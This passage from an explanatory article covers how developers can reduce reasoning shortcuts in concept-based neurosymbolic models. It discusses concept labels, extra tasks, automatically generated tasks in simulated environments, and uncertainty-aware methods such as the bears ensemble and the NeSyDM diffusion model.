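A small set of concept labels is probably the better choice when the concepts are easy to see and the extractor reads each item separately. Extra tasks make more sense when the outcomes are already recorded, the rules are well understood, and labelling the concepts would take an expert or a great many images. Developers can also use both. After training on the car's and the ambulance's labels, they would only need to label the red light in scenes with a pedestrian.

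Neither remedy has been shown to prevent all shortcuts on real driving data. The survey lists ordinary concept labels and prototypes as failing to do so on BDD-OIA, where joint training is untested.

### Generating tasks automatically

Marconato and colleagues sketch a way to automate the search for extra tasks. One program would generate candidate rules, and a tool such as countrss would count how many shortcuts each rule removes. They call this approach naive because it can be very slow and requires the true concepts, which developers usually don't have. How to construct such tasks efficiently remains an open problem.

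A program can easily propose the rule "is the first digit larger than the second?", but it can't use the rule to label an image without knowing the digits. If developers know the digits, they can train the concept extractor on them directly. Automatic search therefore seems most useful for choosing among outcomes that someone has already recorded, such as the columns of a driving log.

Simulated environments avoid this problem because they produce their own labels. The survey describes a reinforcement learning task in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a pickaxe and a gem before a door, while avoiding lava. The reward doesn't depend on which object the agent reaches first, so the network can swap the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem". The swap does no harm in this task but can cause failures when another task uses the same concepts. Rewarding the agent for reaching the gem before the pickaxe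 would separate the two concepts, and the simulator could compute that reward without an annotator.

Parts of such a system already exist. According to the survey, researchers increasingly generate environments and tasks automatically from prior knowledge, and a 2024 algorithm finds the shortcuts in tasks like this one more than a thousand times faster than brute force. Combining the two to choose training tasks would be a natural next step.

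### Reporting the remaining doubt

If developers can't afford more labels of either kind, they can at least make the model indicate which concepts are uncertain. Ordinary training doesn't do this because it tends to make the network confident in whichever grounding it has learned.

A method called bears trains several extractors, using a loss term that pushes them towards different groundings, and averages their predictions. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten extractors are enough in practice. For example, four groundings remain after training on the car's and the ambulance's labels. An ensemble that represented all four equally would identify every pedestrian with certainty but give the red light a probability of 50% whenever a pedestrian was present. Both vehicles would still act correctly, and users would know not to trust the red-light prediction in those scenes.

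A single network that predicts each concept independently often can't represent this kind of uncertainty without getting labels wrong, as in the example of reading 4 and 5 in either order. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, uses one diffusion model instead of an ensemble. It starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. In experiments the survey summarises, it matched or improved on bears both in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

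These estimates can also reduce the cost of concept labels. Developers can ask annotators to label the most uncertain concepts first. The survey reports that this works better than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's confidence. The method can fail if all the extractors learn the same shortcut. Networks trained on MNAdd-Shortcut often read 4 as 9, and an ensemble of networks that all did this would be confidently wrong. Developers should therefore label a few concepts on which the extractors agree, too.
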